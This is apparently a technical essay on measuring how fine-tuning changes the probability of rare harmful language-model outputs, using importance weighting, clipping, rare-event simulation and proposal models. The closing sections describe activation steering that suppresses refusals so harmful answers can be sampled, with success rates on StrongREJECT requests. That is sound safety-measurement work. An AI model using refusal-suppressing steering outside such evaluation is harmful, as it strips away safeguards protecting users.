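A fine-tuning step that barely changes the probability of most outputs may still make a few outputs many times more likely. Statisticians call the corresponding problem in medical studies weak overlap. Some patients received a treatment they were very unlikely to get, so they are given extreme weights. Yang and colleagues found in simulations that doubly robust estimates could become less accurate than the outcome model alone, and they traced most of the problem to these patients. In one setting with correct weights but a wrong outcome model, the average error size was 5.08 among patients with the most extreme treatment probabilities and 0.16 among the middle half. The outcome model also tends to be least accurate for these patients, because the data used to fit it include few similar examples.

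There are three common remedies. Trimming discards observations with extreme treatment probabilities. Clipping keeps them but caps their weights. Overlap weighting gives the most weight to patients who could easily have received either treatment and very little to the rest.

In Yang and colleagues' simulations, when about a tenth of patients received the treatment and overlap was poor, trimming patients with a treatment probability below 5% or above 95% reduced the doubly robust estimator's root mean squared error from 2.31 to 0.25. Overlap weighting reduced it to 0.20. But every simulated patient had the same treatment effect, so trimming did not change the average effect.

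Yang and colleagues also compared two operations for uterine fibroids in a registry of 1,060 women. The estimated difference in quality of life was 4.93 points without trimming, 3.73 after trimming at 10% and 3.55 with overlap weighting. The confidence intervals are wide enough for these differences to be chance, but the three estimates also describe different groups of women, who may respond differently to the operations. Studying a different group may be acceptable in medicine, since doctors most need guidance on patients for whom either operation is reasonable. Yang and colleagues recommend changing the target population in this way when overlap is poor.

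For a fine-tuning step, the outputs with extreme weights may be the whole reason for the measurement. Suppose harm rises from 1.0 to 1.2 per 100,000, and that the entire rise comes from one unusual kind of harmful output. It makes up 0.02 of the original 1.0, and the step makes it 11 times as likely, so it now accounts for 0.22. The other harmful outputs stay at 0.98. With different treatments of the likelihood ratio, the estimates per 100,000 are, on average:

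| Method | Estimated p′ | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Full ratio | 1.20 | +0.20 |
| Ratio clipped at 2 | 1.02 | +0.02 |
| Outputs with ratios above 2 removed from p′ | 0.98 | −0.02 |

Clipping hides nine tenths of the increase, and removing the outputs from the estimate of p′ makes the increase look like an improvement. Overlap weighting would cause a similar error if the developer applied it to prompts, because it would give the most weight to prompts that the two versions answer alike.

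Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Overlap-Weighted Orthogonal Meta-Learner for Treatment Effect Estimation over Time*, object that choosing a clipping threshold properly requires knowing the outcomes patients would have had under other treatments. A developer is better off than a doctor because they can sample from π′ and check how often the ratio exceeds the threshold. That frequency is an upper limit on the harm clipping can hide. But if the ratio exceeds the threshold for none of 10,000 sampled responses, the true frequency could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which is 150 times the change in the example.

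### Correcting for what trimming removes

Trimming can also destroy double robustness. *Doubly Robust Estimators with Weak Overlap* (Ma, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations with samples of 10,000 in which the true effect was zero, the weights came from a correct model and the outcome model was wrong. A doubly robust estimator should still work in this case, because it needs only one of the two models to be correct. But after trimming at 5%, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 71% of the time, and at 10% only 34%. Trimming removed the weighted correction for the discarded observations, so the estimator relied on the wrong outcome model for them. Fine-tuning resembles this case because the developer has exact weights but probably a poor outcome model for rare harms.

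Ma and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the remaining observations and use it to estimate what the discarded ones would have contributed. With this correction, coverage returned to 94–95%, and the estimate still applied to the original population.

They also reanalysed data on American 401(k) retirement accounts. The standard doubly robust estimate was that taking part reduced people's net financial assets by $13,042, largely because of two people with effective weights of about 31 and 98. The corrected estimate was a gain of $8,864, in line with earlier research. Across four applications, existing doubly robust methods had standard errors 1.8 to 6.6 times as large as those of the corrected method.

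Dorn (2025), in *How Much Weak Overlap Can Doubly Robust T-Statistics Handle?*, keeps the usual confidence interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate and lowers the clipping threshold as the sample grows. A few extreme weights still dominate if the threshold falls too fast, and the bias from clipping remains larger than the noise if it falls too slowly. For a range of rates in between, the interval is valid in large samples.

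Dorn describes how severe weak overlap is with a tail parameter. At a value of 2, treatment probabilities near zero are about as common as any others. Above 2, they become rarer as they approach zero, and ordinary rates of accuracy are possible. Below 2, they can be concentrated near zero, and an estimator that weights by their inverse no longer follows a bell curve, even if the statistician knows the probabilities exactly. The clipped doubly robust estimator can still give valid intervals in this case if the outcome and the treatment probability both vary smoothly enough with the patient's characteristics.

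This may need a lot of data to work. In Dorn's simulations with very weak overlap, tests rejected the true value somewhat too often with 1,000 or 10,000 observations, and at almost exactly the intended rate with 100,000. In a well-known dataset on right heart catheterisation, the standard error rose by only 5.1% when the analysis included the patients whom a 10% trimming rule would discard.

Neither method transfers easily to rare harms. Ma and colleagues' curve needs informative observations near the trimming threshold, and a sample with eight harmful outputs may have none there. Dorn's theorems assume that the outcome is never perfectly predictable, but a refusal is never harmful, so its outcome is perfectly predictable. The smoothness requirement also gets stricter as the number of characteristics grows, and a text has a great many.

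### Clipping in language-model training

Developers routinely clip ratios when they train language models by reinforcement learning. The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), raises the probability of tokens in responses that scored well and lowers it in those that scored badly. Once training has pushed a token's ratio past the end of a fixed range around one, the token stops contributing to the update unless the update would move the ratio back. According to Fakoor and colleagues, newer algorithms mostly change how this limit works. GRPO keeps the fixed range, DAPO lets its upper and lower ends differ, and CISPO keeps only a cap on large weights.

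GSPO replaces the full ratio with the geometric mean of the token ratios, which makes training more stable. For the earlier 500-token response that became about 145 times as likely, the geometric mean is only 1.01, so a harm estimate that used it as a weight would miss nearly all of the increase.

Clipping also affects unlikely tokens more than likely ones. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) derives that, for a small update, the variance of a token's ratio is roughly proportional to (1 − π)², where π is the token's probability. A token with a probability of 1% therefore has nearly 100 times the variance of one at 90%, and is much more likely to exceed the limit. In the paper's experiments, unlikely tokens dominated the updates when the responses were fresh, but clipping removed most of these tokens' influence as the responses became more outdated.

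Clipping is a particular problem for measuring rare harms. When a model normally refuses dangerous requests, a harmful answer probably has to begin with an unlikely token, so a clipped estimate would tend to lose the outputs the developer is looking for.

For training, the trade-off can be reasonable, because an update only has to improve the model, and a slightly wrong direction may be better than an unstable one. But *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* notes that hard clipping discards information from the tokens that have changed most, while softer versions keep it but are sensitive to their settings. Huang and colleagues found that capping the whole-response ratio at 8 delayed training collapse longer than the other clipping and masking methods they tried, but did not prevent it. Some algorithms correct for what clipping removes. *EPIC* (2026) gives the example of ACER, which combines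 capped weights with an explicit bias correction, much as Ma and colleagues do for trimmed data.

A developer with access to both models can measure the change better by sampling from both and using Jeunen's weights. In the example where one unusual kind of harm became 11 times as likely, its weight would be 1.67, which wouldn't need clipping, and the estimate would be right on average. The estimate's variance would be about one-thirteenth that of an A/B test with the same number of responses. But only about one response in 800,000 would contain this kind of harm, and a sample without any would give an estimate of zero.

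## Rare events: low variance is not low relative error

An estimate of how much a rare harm's probability changed can have low variance and still have high relative error, because the change itself may be tiny. A small fine-tuning step barely changes the probability of any output, so every likelihood ratio is close to one and every score weight H is close to zero, which keeps the variance low. The argument for using these estimators on rare harms is that low variance makes the estimate usable, and that a good outcome model can remove any remaining noise.

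This is roughly right for common outcomes. For rare harms, small weights still produce low variance, but low variance is much less useful than it seems, and the other claims can be false. We derived the sample-size formula and worked cases below from standard variance formulas, except where we name a source.

### Small compared with what?

Suppose a harm occurs once in 100,000 responses, and we estimate its probability p by counting harmful outputs among 10,000 samples from π. The standard error is about 3 per 100,000, which is small in absolute terms but about three times p. If the harm were a hundred times rarer, the standard error would fall to about 0.3 per 100,000, but the estimate would be worse because the error would be about 32 times p.

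The useful measure is relative error, the standard error divided by the quantity estimated. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020) makes this point about rare events in general, and notes that estimating a probability p to a given relative error by plain sampling takes a sample size roughly proportional to 1/p.

Effective sample size does not detect large relative error. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) gives an example in which the proposal and the target are the same bell curve, so every weight is exactly one and the effective sample size equals the actual one. The task is to estimate the probability of landing beyond some distance from the centre. As that distance grows, the variance of the estimate shrinks towards zero while its relative error grows without limit, and the effective sample size stays the same.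 Similarly, when a fine-tuning step changes almost nothing, the weights are close to one and the effective sample size is close to the actual one, even if the relative error for a rare harmful output is large.

The variance limit that Lai and Wager prove for their estimator is also absolute. It depends on the number of steps, the largest possible outcome, and caps on the typical size of the score weights and of the direct terms, but not on the probability of the outcome. With a single step, both caps at 0.1 and a million samples, it allows a standard error of up to 30 per 100,000, which is 150 times the size of a rise from 1.0 to 1.2 per 100,000. The actual error may be far smaller, but we can't tell from the theorem.

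### The number of harmful outputs in the sample

To see what sample size a rare harm requires, take the weighted estimate without an outcome model. Let H now stand for the score weight of a whole response (either the sum of its token weights or the full likelihood ratio minus one). The estimate is the average of h × H over n responses from π. Its mean is p × E[H | harm], where E[H | harm] is the average weight among harmful outputs. Its variance is about p × E[H² | harm]/n, because nearly all responses contribute zero. Dividing the variance by the squared mean gives the squared relative error r², and solving for n gives

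$$n\approx\frac{\mathbb{E}[H^2\mid\text{harm}]}{\mathbb{E}[H\mid\text{harm}]^2}\cdot\frac{1}{p\,r^2}.$$

If the developer takes a step half as large and every weight halves, the top and bottom of the first fraction both fall by a factor of four, so n stays the same. The size of the policy change cancels, but the factor 1/p remains.

Multiplying n by p gives the number of harmful outputs that the sample needs to contain. This is at least 1/r², because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average:

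| Relative error | Harmful outputs needed, at least | Responses if p is 1 in 100,000 | Responses if p is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 400,000 | 4 million |
| 20% | 25 | 2.5 million | 25 million |
| 10% | 100 | 10 million | 100 million |

Reweighting therefore removes the extra cost of comparing two nearly identical models, but a developer still has to find enough harmful outputs.

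Even if we only need to show that the change is small compared with p, not estimate it precisely, a small standard error is not enough by itself. The standard error as a fraction of p is √(E[H² | harm]/(np)), which shrinks along with the weights. If every harmful output has a weight of 0.02, a sample expected to contain only 0.04 harmful outputs gives a standard error of 10% of p. But about 96% of such samples contain no harmful output, so the conclusion that the change is small rests entirely on the assumption that the weights are 0.02. If we already knew that no harmful output had become more than 2% more likely, we would know without sampling that p had risen by at most 2%.

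Rare-event simulation has two standard efficiency criteria. An estimator has bounded relative error if the sample size needed for a given relative error stays below a fixed limit as p approaches 0. Asymptotic efficiency is weaker: the sample size may grow, but more slowly than any power of 1/p. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) defines both and notes that bounded relative error is sometimes too strict to achieve. Estimators that reweight samples from π meet neither criterion, because the required n grows in proportion to 1/p.

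Suppose we estimate p′ from n samples drawn from some proposal. Keeping only the harmful outputs of π′ and rescaling their probabilities to sum to one gives a harmful-only distribution. For each harmful output, consider the ratio of its probability under this distribution to its probability under the proposal. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) prove in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* that the relative error of the estimate vanishes if and only if this ratio, for a typical harmful output from π′, becomes negligible compared with n. If a fine-tuning step makes every harmful output 1.2 times as likely and we sample from π, the ordinary likelihood ratio is only 1.2, but the ratio in the theorem is 1/p, or 100,000, so n has to be many times larger than 100,000.

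### When every harmful output becomes 1.2 times as likely

This case, the earlier example with p at 1 in 100,000, is about as favourable as a rare harm can get. Mixture weights cut the required sample from 86 million responses to about 710,000.

The raw counts would contain about 950 harmful outputs and the weighted sample about eight. More are needed with raw counts because the developer has to tell two noisy counts apart. In the weighted sample, each harmful output has a known weight of 1.2, meaning it has become 1.2 times as likely, so the developer only has to estimate the original rate of harmful outputs and multiply it by 1.2.

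If the sample contains eight harmful outputs on average, the usual 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, contains the true change only about 89% of the time. Nearly all the intervals that miss are too low, because a sample with few harmful outputs produces both a low estimate and a small standard error. An exact interval for a count of eight runs from 3.5 to 15.8. In this example, that corresponds to a rise of between 0.09 and 0.39 per 100,000, compared with a true rise of 0.20.

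Bounded relative error would not automatically fix this. In *Robustness Properties for Simulations of Highly Reliable Systems*, Tuffin, L'Ecuyer and Sandmann list "bounded normal approximation" as a separate property. It concerns whether the bell-curve approximation behind the interval remains adequate as the event gets rarer.

A bigger problem is that eight harmful outputs may not represent the rest. The exact interval assumes that every harmful output has the same weight. If one tenth of harmful outputs were of a different kind, with a very different weight, a sample of eight would include none of them about 43% of the time.

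### An output that the old model almost never produces

Suppose a fine-tuning step raises the probability of one harmful output from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100,000 and leaves everything else almost unchanged. At 4.3 billion messages a day, users would receive this output about 43,000 times a day, up from about 43.

The two versions are nearly identical by the usual measures. They share 99.999% of their probability. The chi-square divergence is about (10⁻⁵)²/10⁻⁸ = 0.01, so the effective sample size is 99% of the actual one.

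Yet a million samples from π contain this output 0.01 times on average, so about 99% of sets of that size miss it. In those sets, all the weights are close to one and the effective sample size is nearly 100%. In the other 1%, the output usually appears once, with a likelihood ratio of 1,000. The effective sample size then drops to about 50%, and the estimated change is 100 times too large. The estimator is right on average only because these rare overestimates offset the many estimates of zero. Reaching a relative error of 20% would take 2.5 billion samples from π.

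Overlap on harmful outputs, calculated only over outputs with h = 1, has failed. If this output is the only harmful one, its probability under π is just 0.1% of its probability under π′. Overall overlap can't reveal this because harmful outputs make up so little of the total probability. In general, a chi-square divergence of 0.01 still allows harmful outputs with a total probability of 1 in 100,000 to become up to 33 times as likely. This limit loosens as the harm gets rarer, reaching about 1,000 times for a harm of 1 in 100 million, as in this case.

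The error also tends to make the fine-tuning step look safer than it is. Samples from the old model, π, contain the harmful outputs that the step removed, and the weights on those outputs show the improvement. The samples probably don't contain harmful outputs that the step introduced, so a developer who samples only from π will tend to miss them.

Checking the estimated variance doesn't help either. A common practice is to sample until the estimated variance falls below some tolerance. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved that this rule is very likely to stop by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance, whatever the two distributions are and whatever quantity the analyst wants to estimate. But the required sample size depends heavily on the distributions. They showed that it is roughly the exponential of the Kullback–Leibler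 divergence, the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio. For a rare event, the relevant divergence is between the harmful-only distribution and the proposal, which gives a threshold of 100 million samples in our example.

That figure is not an artefact of squaring a few huge weights. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), which restates the result for rare events, points out that rare, very large weights dominate any analysis based on second moments, while averaging the logarithms of the weights reduces their influence. Even with logarithms, the required sample size here is 100 million.

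Elvira and colleagues suggest a more informative effective sample size, in which each weight is multiplied by the size of the outcome before squaring and adding. For a change in harm, we can adapt this to

$$\text{ESS}_{\text{harm}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i h_iH_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\left(h_iH_i\right)^2}.$$

Only harmful outputs contribute. If they all have the same weight, the result is the number of harmful outputs. In general, one divided by the square root of the result is the sample estimate of the relative error. With no harmful outputs, the result is zero divided by zero. This is a much better warning than 99%, though it gives no information about kinds of harm missing from the sample.

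### Sampling the new model as well

The obvious remedy for an output that π hardly ever produces is to sample from π′ too. With half the responses from each version, the output in our example appears about five times in a million responses, and fewer than 1% of such samples miss it. Its mixture weight is

$$\frac{10^{-5}-10^{-8}}{\tfrac12\left(10^{-5}+10^{-8}\right)}\approx 1.996,$$

instead of 999. A relative error of 20% now takes about 5 million responses in total, or one five-hundredth of the number from π alone.

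The bound on the weights also gives a guarantee. Because Jeunen's weights never exceed 2 in size with an even split, w² is at most 2|w|. If the step moves all harmful outputs in the same direction, the average of |w| × h is just the size of the change, δ. The variance is then at most 2δ/n, and

$$n\le\frac{2}{\delta\,r^2}$$

responses are enough for a relative error of r. The developer doesn't need to know anything about overlap to use this. For a change of 1 per 100,000 and a relative error of 20%, the limit is 5 million, so our example is almost exactly the worst case.

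A weight of 1.996 is practically the same as the weight of 2 in an ordinary A/B test. When overlap on harmful outputs is poor, knowing the exact probabilities helps very little, and the developer might as well count harmful outputs. Counting works reasonably well here because the change is large compared with the original harm. The number of responses needed now scales with roughly 1/p′ instead of 1/p, which is better, but a new harm with a probability of 1 in 10 million would still require half a billion responses.

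### Drift in wording

A more ordinary case lies between these two. Suppose the step makes harmful outputs about 1.2 times as likely on average, but also changes the model's style, making some words slightly more likely and others slightly less for reasons unrelated to harm. Two responses with the same dangerous content but different wording then have different weights.

We can put this into the sample-size formula. Let the total weight of a harmful response average 0.2, and suppose that each of its 500 tokens adds random variation with variance v, independently of the others. Then E[H² | harm] is 0.2² + 500v, and the first fraction in the formula becomes 1 + 500v/0.04. For a relative error of 20% with p at 1 in 100,000:

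| Typical random change per token | v | Sample size multiplied by | Responses from π |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 2.5 million |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 2.25 | 5.6 million |
| 3.2% | 0.001 | 13.5 | 34 million |
| 10% | 0.01 | 126 | 315 million |

Comparing raw counts from the two versions would take about 275 million responses in total for the same relative error. In the last row, then, style changes of 10% per token have used up the entire advantage of reweighting. (Mixture weights can't do worse than counting, so a developer who samples both versions at least avoids losing ground.)

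Taking a smaller step doesn't help. Halving the step reduces the average weight to 0.1 and halves the random changes too, so the multiplier stays the same. The multiplier depends on the step's direction, in particular on how much of the change concerns harm. A fine-tune that teaches a model a new tone is a bad case, because it mostly changes wording.

The numerical mismatch between the sampling and training software also adds noise that doesn't shrink with the step, which matters when the step is very small. Suppose this mismatch adds an independent random error of 0.1% per token. With an average weight of 0.2, the required sample size rises by only about 1%. If the step is a hundred times smaller and the average weight is 0.002, the same error multiplies the required sample size by 126. The required sample size is therefore independent of the size of the policy change only while the developer's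 probabilities are accurate enough to resolve that change.

Harmful outputs can also move in opposite directions. If half become 20% more likely and half become 18% less likely, the average weight is 0.01 and the multiplier is 362. The net change is then probably the wrong thing to measure, because a value near zero could hide a serious new problem. A developer would do better to report the two kinds of harm separately.

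### What a correct outcome model can remove

An outcome model should reduce wording noise. The doubly robust estimator multiplies each token's weight by h − q, the difference between the actual outcome and the outcome model's prediction. Once a response contains something that makes it harmful whatever follows, a correct q is 1, so h − q is zero and later tokens add no noise. Suppose this happens a fifth of the way through a 500-token response, and the step's effect on harm comes from the tokens before that point. Then only 100 tokens contribute wording noise, and with a typical random change of 10% per token, the multiplier falls from 126 to about 26.

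Before that point the outcome model helps much less, because the terms for the early tokens of a harmful response keep almost their full size. These large terms appear only in harmful responses, so the factor 1/p remains for any part of the effect from tokens chosen long before the harm was settled. The potential estimator of Re and colleagues could in principle average out this noise too, but only with accurate predictions for prefixes that are still very unlikely to lead to harm.

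The direct part of the estimator can also add avoidable noise, depending on how it is written. For token swaps, Lai and Wager give two versions that agree on average. The first takes the average prediction under π′ and subtracts the prediction for the token that π actually drew. The second subtracts the average prediction under π instead. With a tiny step and a correct q, the first version adds up to about −1 over a harmful response, because the prediction rises from almost zero to one as the response unfolds. This happens however small the step is, so the estimate is roughly as noisy as a plain count. The second version shrinks with the step, so a developer who can compute every token's probability under π should use it.

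All of this assumes a correct q, which has to be learned from data. *Logistic Regression for Rare Events* (Allison, 2012) explains that the difficulty depends less on an event's rate than on the number of cases. At a rate of 2%, 20 events among 1,000 observations are a problem, 200 among 10,000 may be enough, and 2,000 among 100,000 are plenty. Epidemiologists have a similar rule of thumb. *TMLE for Rare Outcomes* (Balzer et al., 2016) cites simulations in which estimates could be biased and inference unreliable with fewer than ten events per variable in the regression. It also cites work showing that standard logistic models can substantially underestimate the probability of a rare event.

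For a harm that occurs once in 100,000 responses, collecting 200 harmful outputs from π to train a good outcome model takes 20 million responses. If the harmful outputs have similar weights, the weighted estimate from those same responses has a relative error of 7%, so the outcome model is unnecessary. When wording noise is heavy, the weighted estimate needs far more than 200 harmful outputs to be that accurate, and a trained outcome model can still help.

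Balzer and colleagues note that several epidemiologists recommend methods based on the probability of treatment, such as weighting, when there are very few events, because these methods avoid modelling the outcome. In one set of simulations, they were less biased and more efficient than logistic regression when there were fewer than eight events per variable. A developer with exact token probabilities has even more reason to follow this advice.

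Balzer and van der Laan (2013), in *Estimating Effects on Rare Outcomes*, built prior knowledge into the outcome model by keeping every predicted risk within limits that the analyst sets in advance. Their estimator uses the weights to adjust the model's predictions within those limits, then averages them. In simulations it performed at least as well as the alternatives, including the standard doubly robust estimator, and it remained doubly robust. Its estimates can't fall outside the possible range, so an estimated probability of harm is never negative.

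Limits like these could stop an outcome model from predicting ten harmful outputs in a million when the true rate is one in a million, but they are harder to set for text than for patients. A developer may be confident that no ordinary prompt has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to harm. Halfway through a dangerous answer, though, the true chance may be one in two, and a low limit would make the prediction worse. The method therefore suits predictions made from the prompt alone much better than predictions made at every token. Balzer and colleagues also use a far more common outcome than a one-in-a-million output as their example of a rare one: tuberculosis in sub-Saharan Africa, with 255 cases per 100,000 person-years.

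### Derivatives of rare failures in engineering

Reliability engineers faced almost the same problem decades ago. They wanted to know how a small change in one component's failure rate would affect the chance that a system breaks down, when breakdowns were too rare to simulate directly. Their likelihood-ratio method multiplies an indicator of breakdown by the sum of the score weights along the simulated history, which is the forward form of the marginal effect.

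Nakayama, in *Asymptotics of Likelihood Ratio Derivative Estimators*, proved that under ordinary simulation the relative errors of these derivatives grow without limit as breakdowns become rarer. Some derivatives are no worse in this respect than the breakdown probability itself, and others are far worse. One example is a system with two units of type 1, two of type 2 and a single unit of type 3. It breaks down when all units of any type have failed. A repairer fixes units at rate 1, while units of types 1 and 2 fail at a small rate ε and the type 3 unit fails at rate ε³. Each simulated run starts with the first failure and ends with either a breakdown or a full repair. If ε is 1 in 100,000, about one run in 100,000 ends in a breakdown. Nakayama's formulas then imply these sample sizes:

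| Quantity | Relative error from one run | Runs for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of breakdown | 1/√ε | 10 million |
| Its derivative in the type 1 failure rate | √5/√ε | 50 million |
| Its derivative in the type 3 failure rate | 2/ε | 4 trillion |

The factor of five in the second row matches our sample-size formula. Half of the breakdowns come from type 1 units and half from type 2. For a proportional increase in the type 1 failure rate, breakdowns from type 1 units have a weight of 1.5 and those from type 2 units have a weight of −0.5, because a type 1 unit is now more likely to be the first to fail. The average weight is 0.5 and the average squared weight is 1.25, which is five times 0.5².

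The third row is the engineering counterpart of an output that the old model almost never produces. The type 3 unit causes about one in 400,000 breakdowns, so an ordinary simulation almost never includes a breakdown caused by it. But a single failure of this unit stops the system, so a small absolute increase in its failure rate raises the breakdown probability about 50,000 times as much as the same increase for type 1.

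Nakayama also found that the derivative with respect to a failure rate is as easy to estimate as the breakdown probability if a given percentage change in that rate has one of the largest effects on the system. This may explain why the method often gave encouraging results. *Likelihood Ratio Sensitivity Analysis for Markovian Models of Highly Dependable Systems* reports extensive experiments in which the derivative estimates were not significantly noisier than the estimates of the quantities themselves. But a quantity that is easy to estimate can still have a derivative that is hard to estimate. *On derivative estimation of the mean time to failure* (Nakayama, 1998) showed that this happens even with an average that involves no rare event and that ordinary simulation estimates well.

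The engineers solved this with balanced failure biasing, which simulates a system where failures are much more common than in the real one and then reweights the results. Whenever a repair is also possible, the simulation typically gives failures a total probability between 0.5 and 0.9. In the example, with that probability at 0.5, about 1,700 runs give the breakdown probability to within 10%, and this number stays the same however small ε becomes. Nakayama proved that every derivative also has bounded relative error under this method, including the one that would otherwise have taken 4 trillion runs.

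A better proposal can still have problems. Beh and colleagues studied a standard test case in which the rare event is a Gaussian variable exceeding a high threshold. With the best Gaussian proposal, the required sample size no longer depends on how rare the event is. But the weights have such heavy tails that Beh and colleagues conjecture plain sampling may converge faster once it has produced enough rare events. In *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, Choi and Glynn (2025) note that a proposal with well-controlled relative variance is not easy to construct in practice, and they study what happens with imperfect ones.

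Reliability engineers know which events in their simulation are failures, so they can construct a proposal by making those events more likely. A developer usually doesn't know which tokens will start a harmful answer and needs another source for the proposal, such as a different model that gives harmful answers more often.

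## Sampling from a model that misbehaves more often

A developer can adapt the engineers' method to text by sampling from a second model, the proposal g, that misbehaves more often, and weighting each response by w = π/g. If one response in ten from g is harmful for some prompt, compared with one in a million from π, a few thousand responses from g will contain hundreds of harmful ones, and the developer can use their weights to estimate p.

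The sample-size formula shows what becomes of the factor 1/p. Let s be the chance that a response from g is harmful. For a relative error of r, the same steps as before give

$$n\approx\frac{\mathbb{E}_g[w^2\mid\text{harm}]}{\mathbb{E}_g[w\mid\text{harm}]^2}\cdot\frac{1}{s\,r^2},$$

with s where p used to be. If all harmful responses have the same weight, a relative error of 20% takes 250 samples from g, against 25 million from π.

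In practice the weights vary. If their logarithms follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ among harmful responses from g, the first fraction equals exp(σ²). For a 500-token response whose token ratios vary independently, the cost rises as follows:

| σ | Typical variation per token | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 250 |
| 1 | 4.5% | 680 |
| 2 | 9% | 14,000 |
| 3 | 13% | 2 million |
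| 4 | 18% | 2.2 billion |

At about 15% per token, the proposal needs as many samples as plain sampling, and beyond that it needs more. The number of samples needed depends on how much the weights differ from one another, not on how small they are. A proposal can make every harmful response 100,000 times as likely without requiring extra samples if it raises them all by about the same factor.

### The best possible proposal

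The variance of the estimate depends on the sum of π²h/g over all outputs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum can't be smaller than p², and it equals p² only if

$$g^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,h(x,y)}{p}.$$

This is the harmful-only distribution from the previous section. Every sample from it is harmful and has a weight of exactly p, so a single sample would give the right answer. But we would have to know p to compute the distribution's probabilities, and in general we can't sample from it directly.

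The best proposal is different for estimating a change in harm. Re and colleagues give the general rule that the best proposal for estimating the average of any function f under π is proportional to π|f|. The change p′ − p is the average of h(π′/π − 1) under π, so its best proposal is proportional to |π′ − π|h. Each sample then counts as either +C or −C, where C is the sum of |π′ − π|h over all outputs. If the step makes all harmful outputs more likely, or all of them less likely, the signs agree and the variance is zero. If half become 20% more likely and half become 18% less likely, even this ideal proposal needs 9,000 samples for a relative error of 20%, because the increases and decreases nearly cancel.

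The ideal proposal for π can be very different from the ideal proposal for the difference. Suppose the old model produces various harms at a total rate of 1 in 100,000, which the fine-tuning step doesn't change, but the step raises the rate of one new kind of harm from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100,000. The ideal proposal for π produces the new kind about once in 1,000 samples, so estimating the change to within 20% takes about 25,000 samples. The ideal proposal for the difference produces only the new kind. A developer who studies only the old model's harms will therefore build a poor tool for finding the harms that fine-tuning introduced.

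A reasonable compromise is to aim for (π + π′)h, which covers the harms of both versions. In this example, it produces the new kind of harm a third of the time, and about 50 samples are enough.

### Scoring both versions with the same samples

The developer doesn't need a separate set of samples for each version. Once g has produced a response and the judge has labelled it, both models can compute its probability, and the estimated change is

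$$\hat\delta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_i\,\frac{\pi'(y_i\mid x)-\pi(y_i\mid x)}{g(y_i\mid x)}.$$

In the three-output example at the start, a harmful answer from g has a weight of 0.0020 under π and 0.0024 under π′. Half of the samples are harmful, so 10,000 samples give an estimated change of 0.0002, with an error of 1%. With a separate set of 10,000 samples for each version, the error would be about 8%, because the random errors in the two estimates would no longer cancel.

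The relative change can be even easier to estimate. The ratio p′/p is the average of π′/π over the old model's harmful outputs, and we can estimate it by averaging π′/π over the harmful samples with weights w. If the step made every harmful output 1.2 times as likely, this gives exactly 1.2 even when the estimate of p is wrong by a factor of ten. A developer might therefore establish that a harm rose by 20% with only a rough idea of how common it is. This method works only for harms that the proposal produces.

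### Steered models as proposals

Angell and colleagues built such proposals for five safety-trained models. They first took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of dangerous queries, without any of the tricks that people use to get around refusals. For each request they generated one answer at temperature 0 and 10,000 at temperature 1. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer was:

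| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe from one answer, but not from 10,000.

The experiments used activation steering, which shifts a model's internal activations as it generates text, to make the model less likely to refuse and harmful answers more common. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but it moves the model further from the original and makes the importance weights more uneven. Blending the steered model's token probabilities with the original's, or switching to the original model after the opening tokens, can limit these effects.

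Handing over to the original model early can greatly reduce the number of samples needed, because every token the original model generates has a ratio of exactly one. In the table of log-weights, 13% variation per token over 500 tokens required 2 million samples. If only the first 50 tokens came from the steered model, and a tenth of the responses were still harmful, about 600 samples would be enough.

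Angell and colleagues chose the settings by the cross-entropy method. They generated k responses with randomly chosen settings, then looked for the proposal g_φ that minimised

$$-\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,h_i\,\log g_\varphi(y_i\mid x),$$

where wᵢ is the response's probability under π divided by its probability under the mixture that produced it. This score is low when g_φ gives high probability to harmful responses that π might plausibly write. Harmful text that π would almost never write has a tiny weight, so a setting gains little by producing it. The developer can score any setting on responses that already exist, without generating new ones. The method does need some harmful responses to start with, since the others contribute nothing to the sum. For each model, the researchers picked one setting using a tenth of the requests, and then used it for all of them.

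The resulting estimates matched those from 10,000 plain samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer. The researchers could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas about 95% of sets of 500 plain samples would contain no harmful answer. They also tried the method on flattery and made-up facts, using 20 harmless questions for each. It was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest where the behaviour was rarest.

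This is precise enough to find the order of magnitude, but not to detect a 20% rise. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the 10,000 plain samples used for comparison contain one harmful answer on average, so the estimate from them has a relative error of about 100%. If 500 steered samples are equally precise, and steering still needs 20 times fewer samples at higher precision, a relative error of 20% would take about 12,500 steered samples per request.

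### Estimates that nobody can check

Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of a harmful response to one request, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, at 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 and zero for Qwen2.5-7B.

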